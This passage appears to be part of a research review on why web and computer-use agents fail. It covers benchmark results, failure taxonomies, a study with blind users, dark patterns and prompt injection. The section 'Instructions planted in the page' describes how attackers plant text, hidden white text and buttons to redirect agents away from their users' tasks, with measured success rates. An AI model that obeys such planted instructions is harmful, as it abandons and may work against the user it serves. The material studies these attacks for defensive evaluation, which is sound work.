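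A change to the harness can prevent this last error without improving the model's vision or planning. In WebVoyager, the typing action clears the box before entering new text, so the agent cannot append to old text by accident.

### Long tasks and visually hard tasks

VisualWebArena also allows a rough comparison between the effects of task length and visual difficulty. Koh and colleagues rated the visual difficulty of each task and estimated how many actions a person would need to complete it. The table gives the success rates of GPT-4V with marks.

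| Actions a person needs | Visually easy | Visually medium | Visually hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 30.1% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Four to nine | 15.2% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| Ten or more | 14.1% | 10.4% | 8.9% |

Among tasks of the same length, success was about 4 to 5 points lower on visually hard tasks than on visually easy ones. Among tasks of the same visual difficulty, it was 10 to 17 points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Some of the groups may be small, so individual success rates are uncertain, but the pattern holds at every task length and level of visual difficulty.

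Longer tasks require more planning and memory, but each extra step also gives the agent another chance to misread something or miss a click. Still, the agent did much better on short tasks with fine visual detail than on long tasks that required only recognising a colour or a shape.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) first checked whether 150 published runs that benchmarks had scored as failures were real failures. Of these, 93 came from four web benchmarks (WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench, which consists of questions about the open web) and 57 from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

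They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task, but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that reported no battery. Five more runs were unclear. Wrong verdicts ranged from none of 24 on WorkArena to five of 23 on WebArena. Like the audit by Gan and colleagues, this one covered only failed runs.

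Dong and colleagues then looked for the cause of the 122 genuine failures. For each one, they labeled the earliest mistake that made the run fail, even if a later mistake was more obvious.

| Group | Cause | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and stopping: 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that changes nothing | 36 |
| | Stopping too early | 8 |
| | Missing or wrong check | 4 |
| Planning: 43 (35.2%) | Repeating a plan without finding another | 20 |
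| | Breaking a condition of the task | 18 |
| | Relying on a feature that does not exist | 5 |
| Execution: 17 (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong element or point | 9 |
| | Giving an invalid command | 6 |
| | Losing information from an earlier step | 2 |
| Other or unclear: 14 (11.5%) | | 14 |

The most common cause of failure was repeating an action that had no effect. On WorkArena, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues classified a loop as a checking failure if the agent had a workable plan but did not notice that nothing was happening, and as a planning failure if it could not think of anything else to try.

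That boundary is hard to apply. The two reviewing models agreed well on whether a failure was real but only moderately on its cause, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The overall ranking is still fairly robust, because planning and checking would lead by almost two to one even if 20 of its runs were really execution errors.

A more serious problem for this question is that no category covers misreading. An agent that mistook a blue tablecloth for a red one would have to be counted under "breaking a condition of the task" or "other". The 13.9% therefore covers clicks, commands and lost information, and some of the remaining failures may have begun with a misreading. The agents are also not the newest, since the 93 web runs come from a collection released in 2025.

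### Workflows that take a person an hour or more

XLANG Lab built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) because the best agents had nearly mastered the short tasks of the original OSWorld. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They involve 31 self-hosted websites for things like email, banking and team chat, as well as desktop programs such as LibreOffice and the design tool FreeCAD. About two thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or services, so the scores don't measure web use alone.

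Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoint credit. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses the strict score in its chart of the results. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 13.0%. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of a corrected version of the original benchmark.

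Newer models have done much better, although changes to the benchmark make the comparison rough. Steel, which runs a leaderboard of agent scores, lists a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and notes that the run used modified tasks and grading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November 2026 model, gives only partial scores on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark.

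| Model | Version | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.1, offline set | – | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.1, offline set | – | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1, offline set | – | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1, offline set | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, offline set | – | 89.3% |

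Fable 5.1's partial score was about six points higher on the later version of the test, so some of the apparent progress comes from the change in test. In the two runs with both scores, the strict score was 34 and 36 points below the partial score. Fable 5.2 may therefore still leave many workflows unfinished despite earning 89.3% of the credit.

XLANG Lab's researchers also read through runs by the models they tested in June, and they name five recurring types of failure. Three of them are failures of memory and checking:

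- Agents miss or ignore information. In a purchase-order task, a chat message changes a rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the list of vendors. The agent goes on working from the old rules.
- Agents do not verify their work or repair errors that they have noticed. In an expense claim, the agent reads the rules, compares bank charges and submits the report, which may still have wrong fields or lack documents.
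- Agents forget details that they gathered early, because they keep them only in their running reasoning and that gets compressed as the task goes on.

The fourth type is weak knowledge of specialist files. In a FreeCAD task, the agent reads the dimensions off an engineering drawing and builds a plausible bracket, but the geometry is wrong. The fifth is slow reaction. On a travel site, the agent finds the close button of a moving pop-up in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

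Across the models, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. In a task where financial evidence was missing, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application when they could have asked the simulated user for the evidence.

Visual work still mattered, but how much depended on the model. GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the credit on tasks that require visual or spatial precision, close to its 49.5% average over all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% on these tasks, about five points below its average.

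On purely web-based tasks, the agents in WebArena-Pro failed in similar ways. Of 633 failed runs by coding assistants, 59.2% earned partial credit. Agents created files on their own computer but didn't put them into the target application, replied with an answer when they should have updated a page, or had trouble coordinating work across several sites. Only 14.5% of the failed runs reached the 50-step limit, while in WebVoyager, 44.4% of failures came from running out of the 15 steps allowed. The tasks and limits differ, but running out of steps no longer seems to be the usual way to fail.

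### Eight blind users over three weeks

Unlike everyday requests, benchmark tasks are carefully worded and have a fixed starting point. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people OLLA, an agent they could operate through a screen reader. Over three weeks, the participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, mostly Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The study did not include web applications.

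GPT-5, the model behind OLLA during the study, fully completed 52.5% of the commands. Four other models, tested later on the same commands, completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. Every model received both of the inputs that web researchers usually compare, a screenshot and a structured list of the controls on the screen.

GPT-5 failed on 597 commands. Four reviewers marked every kind of failure that applied to a run, so the rows in this table overlap.

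| What went wrong for GPT-5 | Commands | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Used a control that did not exist, or missed the right one | 147 | 24.6% |
| Did not find an option behind a menu or dialog | 128 | 21.4% |
| Followed a familiar procedure that did not fit | 102 | 17.1% |
| Dropped a condition of the command | 89 | 14.9% |
| Stopped too early or failed to stop | 76 | 12.7% |
| Chose a common default instead of what the user asked for | 68 | 11.4% |
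| Lost track of an earlier screen or document | 61 | 10.2% |
| Failed to coordinate work across applications | 44 | 7.4% |
| Got a formula or another exact instruction wrong | 35 | 5.9% |

Kodandaram and colleagues counted dropped conditions and stopping errors only among the 431 partly completed commands, so their true shares could be higher.

Many grounding errors, the largest group of failures, have little to do with vision. When a participant asked to protect a Word document with a password, the model looked for the option under the Home tab instead of Review. It relied on an incorrect memory of the program, although it could have opened the tabs to check. The model could also set narrow margins, which appear in a menu, but failed on custom margins, which require a dialog. In one such case, it told the user that Word had no matching option.

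Other commands failed near the end. One agent was asked for Arial at size 14 but changed only the font. Another created a new Excel sheet, did not recognise that it had finished, and kept creating more. A third chose PDF as the export format but never clicked the final Save button. On the partly completed commands, GPT-5 did an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before it went wrong.

Such errors are a bigger problem for a blind user than for a sighted one, who can glance at the document and see that the footer is missing. One participant wanted the agent to ask before it clicked anything important.

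Eight people is a small sample, and the success rate covers only the tasks they chose to try. Some avoided tasks involving banking or passwords, and some stopped assigning a type of task after the agent had failed at it several times. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have since scored almost perfectly on predefined office tasks.

### Why better sight does not repair these failures

An agent sees only part of a website's state, and better vision only helps it read that part more accurately. If two different states produce the same page, the agent can't tell them apart from that page alone. It has to do something that would make them look different, such as reloading the page or opening the saved record, and it has to remember what it saw before.

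Yin and colleagues altered their websites to make the tasks harder, then sorted 3,037 failed runs by type. All six of their text-based agents failed most often by declaring the run finished while a required change was missing. Accepting a misleading sign of success accounted for 34% to 77% of failures, depending on the agent. They call these belief failures. A screenshot would show a false "Saved" message just as the text does.

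In other cases the agent reads the page correctly but is blocked from going further. *BrowserForge* (2026), which describes a system for running many browsers in parallel, attributes 9% of its outcomes to blocked access. The agent mentions the "access denied" page or the CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) in its reasoning, so it has seen the obstacle.

### How a visual mistake turns into a loop

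Failures of seeing and checking overlap when an agent gets stuck on one spot. In the *BrowserForge* runs, the most common failure, at 29%, was a click loop, in which the agent clicked the same point at least four times while the page stayed the same. To get into a loop, the agent has to miss its target and then fail to notice that the click did nothing. Better aim would have prevented the loop, and comparing the screen before and after the first click would have ended it there.

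Researchers classify these loops differently. *BrowserForge* treats them as a gap in perception, while Dong et al. count them as a checking failure when the agent had a workable plan. He et al. would probably have labelled many such runs as stuck in navigation. So when one paper reports that most failures are visual and another reports that few are, part of the difference may come from how each classifies loops. Gan et al. reduce the problem by defining most of their categories through behaviour that a reviewer can observe, with separate entries for a click that changes nothing, an exact repetition of an action, and moving back and forth between pages.

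Poor planning can also make the visual work harder. If an agent looking for the cheapest item in a shop doesn't sort the list by price, it has to compare prices over several pages instead of reading the one at the top, and it may misread one of them. Reviewers would call this a planning failure if they label the earliest mistake, but a visual failure if they label the most obvious one.

Ordinary software could catch many loops without the model's help. Dong and colleagues suggest scanning each run for a repeated action followed by an unchanged screen, which would have flagged the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times. They propose this for diagnosing failed runs, but a harness could run the same check during a task and tell the agent that its last click had no effect. They did not test how accurate the check would be. A slow-loading page also looks unchanged for a few seconds, so the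 software would need to wait before treating a click as failed.

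## Does seeing the page make an agent easier to mislead?

Some websites use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend, such as adding a warranty to the cart without asking. These work on agents too. Whether a screenshot makes an agent more vulnerable depends on where the deception is. A misleading picture can fool an agent that relies on the screenshot, and misleading code can fool one that relies on the accessibility tree. Direct comparisons from 2025 had mixed results. In one, a model fell for dark patterns much more often with a marked screenshot than with the tree. In another, adding a screenshot hardly changed how often a model obeyed instructions planted on the page.

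### When the look and the code disagree

A browser produces both the picture and the accessibility tree from the same code, but a developer can change one without changing the other. For example, a style rule can turn the cable's "Add to cart" button pale grey, so that it looks disabled on the screen, while its line in the tree stays the same. An ARIA label, which names an element for screen readers, can change the tree without changing the screen. If the button's label is "Save for later", the tree lists `button 'Save for later'` but the screen still shows "Add to cart". An agent that picks the button from the tree would put the cable in the cart and report that it had saved it for later.

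Pages that aren't designed to mislead can have such mismatches too, and missing labels are a common one. Google's web.dev guide *Build agent-friendly websites* warns that an agent's visual analysis may discard a covered element even when the cover is transparent.

*SusBench* (2025), a benchmark of dark patterns, describes one pattern that seemed to mislead screenshot-only agents more and another that seemed to mislead agents running on Browser Use more. Browser Use is an open-source harness that supplies page elements from the HTML as well as a screenshot. The first pattern was a pop-up advert with a close button that was hard to see. Browser Use drew a box around the button, while screenshot-only agents had to spot it themselves. The second was an advert disguised as a checkout button, with the word "Advertisement" above it. Browser Use marked the button but left out that word, which may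 have led the model to take the button for the real one. These explanations come from inspecting runs, not from a controlled test.

Changes that a person would never notice can also alter what agents click. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) added off-screen text, element roles and image descriptions to adverts that agents had ignored, and the agents then clicked them reliably.

### Buttons with the wrong labels

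In a test, the web consultancy Merj gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels and asked agents to save a document. One agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs (Zecchini, 2026, *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*).

An agent choosing between two buttons at random would do this about once in 33 million attempts, so something on the page consistently steered it, most likely the labels. A screenshot would probably have revealed the mismatch, since an ARIA label does not change how a button looks, but the agent would still have had to decide whether to trust the label or the screenshot.

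The result comes from one agent on one page that Merj designed to mislead, so it does not show how often agents make this mistake on real sites. Merj also has a commercial interest in such failures, because it has developed a system for monitoring agents on clients' websites. Zecchini warns that the findings are specific to model versions and that an agent that failed a test in December 2025 may pass it now.

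Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* argues that the tree misleads agents less than pixels do. That may be true on most pages, but it depends on developers writing accurate labels.

An agent without vision can also go wrong when every label is correct. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes a Browser Use agent that had to copy the first sentence of a news article. The agent ignored an advert asking for political donations when that was the page's only dark pattern. When the researchers added three pop-ups, the agent opened several at once, kept clicking on things behind them that a person could not have clicked, and pressed "donate now".

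### Dark patterns with and without a screenshot

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 tasks on AI-generated websites and 100 from real sites. Each task includes a dark pattern that a visitor can avoid, such as a pre-ticked box for express shipping, a false claim that an item is about to sell out, or an obstacle to choosing the cheaper option. On copies of the generated pages without the patterns, the six main agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. With the patterns in place, the agents fell for them in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31.0% for people.

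All six agents could see the page. To measure what the input contributes, Cuvin and colleagues ran another model, the open VLM GLM-4.5V, with different inputs:

| Input to GLM-4.5V | Completed the task | Fell for the pattern | Failed outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree alone | 41.7% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Marked screenshot | 46.7% | 65.0% | 11.7% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because an agent can buy both the right item and an unwanted extra. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 60, so this test probably used 60 of the 600 generated tasks.

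On that assumption, the patterns worked in 27 runs with the tree and 39 with the marked screenshot. This gap of 12 is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. But part of the gap arises because the model failed outright more often with the tree, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the trick. Excluding outright failures, the patterns worked in 27 of 44 runs with the tree (61%) and 39 of 53 with the screenshot (74%), a smaller gap that could easily be chance.

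The screenshot's advantage in completed tasks is also misleading. The model completed 17 tasks without being tricked when it had the tree and 14 when it had the screenshot. These counts assume that "failed outright" means the model neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern, which fits the figures.

Cuvin and colleagues suggest that visual cues give dark patterns more to exploit, but their other results offer only limited support for this. Among the four agents run on the same harness, all with marked screenshots, the least effective patterns were those that misdirect through features such as contrasting colours, button sizes and confusing wording. The most effective were obstacles (97% on average) and claims about what other customers do (90%), which rely mostly on extra steps and text. A text-only agent would encounter many of these obstacles and claims too.

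*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) reports that background contrast and an item's size and position strongly influence which item an agent picks, while font styling and text colour have little effect. A shop could therefore steer an agent through page design without making any false statements.

The GLM-4.5V test shows that one 2025 model was easier to mislead when given one kind of screenshot on a few dozen artificial pages. The test replaced the tree with the screenshot and did not try the two together, though many agents use both.

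### Agents that fail before they can be fooled

The study that described the "donate now" click also tested three agents with and without vision, all running on GPT-4o. All three completed fewer tasks with vision. Two of them, Browser Use and the standard WebArena agent, also fell for more dark patterns with vision, while the third, a browser extension called DoBrowser, fell for fewer.

The paper gives a fuller breakdown for the WebArena agent, which reads text, and its VisualWebArena counterpart, which also receives images. Both agents ran three times on each of 88 scenarios that contained a single dark pattern.

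| Outcome | Text | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task and avoided the pattern | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Completed the task but fell for the pattern | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Failed the task and fell for the pattern | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Failed the task but avoided the pattern | 67.2% | 55.7% |

The agent with images fell for the pattern in 31.4% of runs, about twice as often as the text-only agent (14.9%). Almost all of the increase came from runs in which the agent with images also failed the task. The text-only agent more often failed without falling for the pattern, but that doesn't mean it resisted. When the researchers watched 50 such runs from the three weakest agents, most had stalled at an obstacle or given up before reaching the pattern.

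Cuvin and colleagues found the same link between competence and exposure. As Qwen2.5-VL grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, its success rate rose from 11.7% to 38.6%, and the share of patterns that tricked it rose from 43.8% to 73.7%. If screenshots help an agent get further into a task, they will also tend to expose it to more tricks. A fair comparison therefore has to count the tasks that an agent completes without being tricked. By that measure, the agents with vision did slightly worse in both studies, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

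*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* also reports an experiment that changed the code and the look of one subscription pop-up separately. Three of the six agents had always failed on the original pop-up and kept failing on the altered versions. For two of the other three, the code changes hurt performance more than the visual ones. Browser Use's success rate fell by a relative 83% after the code changes and 17% after the visual ones. The rate at which it was tricked by the pattern dropped by 42% after the code changes and stayed the same after the visual ones. The researchers suggest that the agents found the altered pop-up harder to understand, and an agent that cannot operate a pop-up is less likely to be tricked by it. The experiment used only one pop-up and three runs of each version, so the exact percentages mean little.

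### Instructions planted in the page

Dark patterns target human visitors, whereas a prompt injection is text that an attacker plants on a page to make an AI model abandon its user's task. The attacker does not need to control the website, because many sites display text from strangers, such as reviews and calendar invitations.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted messages could mislead web agents on copies of six popular websites. It paired 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted messages and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the message's link or button. Across six models that received only the accessibility tree, 25% of attacks succeeded, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

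They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the tree with and without a screenshot on the calendar site:

| Input to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs | Attack succeeded | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 104 | 8.7% (9 runs) | 12.5% (13 runs) |
| Tree and screenshot | 105 | 10.5% (11 runs) | 8.6% (9 runs) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the attack rate runs from a drop of about 6 points to a rise of about 10. This rules out an effect as large as the 20 points in the GLM-4.5V comparison, but not a doubling of the attack rate. Both agents also completed few of the users' tasks, so the result may not apply to an agent that performs well.

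The design made a large difference unlikely. The planted messages were ordinary text, so the agent read them in the tree in both conditions, and the screenshot mostly repeated what the tree already contained. In the GLM-4.5V comparison, the screenshot replaced the tree. The two comparisons tested different changes to the input and different kinds of deception, so their results do not contradict each other.

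A screenshot could matter more if the attack appeared only in the image or only in the code. Korgul and colleagues mention an incident in which white text invisible to people manipulated Gemini in Gmail. An agent that relies on a screenshot would probably miss such text, while one that reads the code would receive it. They also cite work on attacks through doctored images, which can only affect a model that accepts images. Their framework can plant images, but they left these out because they were expensive to test and hard to produce in large numbers.

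Buttons can mislead agents more often than links do, even when the agents can't see the page. In a controlled test on the email site, Korgul and colleagues gave agents the same 35 messages with either a button or a link. The agents received only the tree. Messages with buttons succeeded 66% of the time against 9% for links with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 46% against 6% with each of the other two models. Because the agents couldn't see a button's size or colour, the difference can only come from how the code describes the element and the wording around it.

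### Warnings and newer models

Some agents recognise a trick and fall for it anyway. One agent in Cuvin and colleagues' tests had to answer whether it opposed *not* allowing a site to share its data. It identified the double negative as deceptive and worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing, but then chose "yes", which allowed the sharing it was trying to refuse. Seeing the page more clearly would not have fixed this reasoning error.

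Warnings help more when they are specific. General descriptions of dark patterns reduced the average rate at which the four main agents fell for them from 74.7% to 62.7%. Telling the agents which kind of pattern was on the page reduced it to 46.1%, still well above the human rate. A real warning system would probably help less, because these warnings always named the right category. When models looked for the patterns themselves, using the screenshot and the page text, they found one in only 63% to 73% of the tasks.

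These input comparisons all used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models vary widely in how easily they are fooled. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports on a test published in November in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus never bought it. The test covered one kind of deception and did not compare inputs, but it suggests the choice of model can matter at least as much as whether the agent gets a screenshot.
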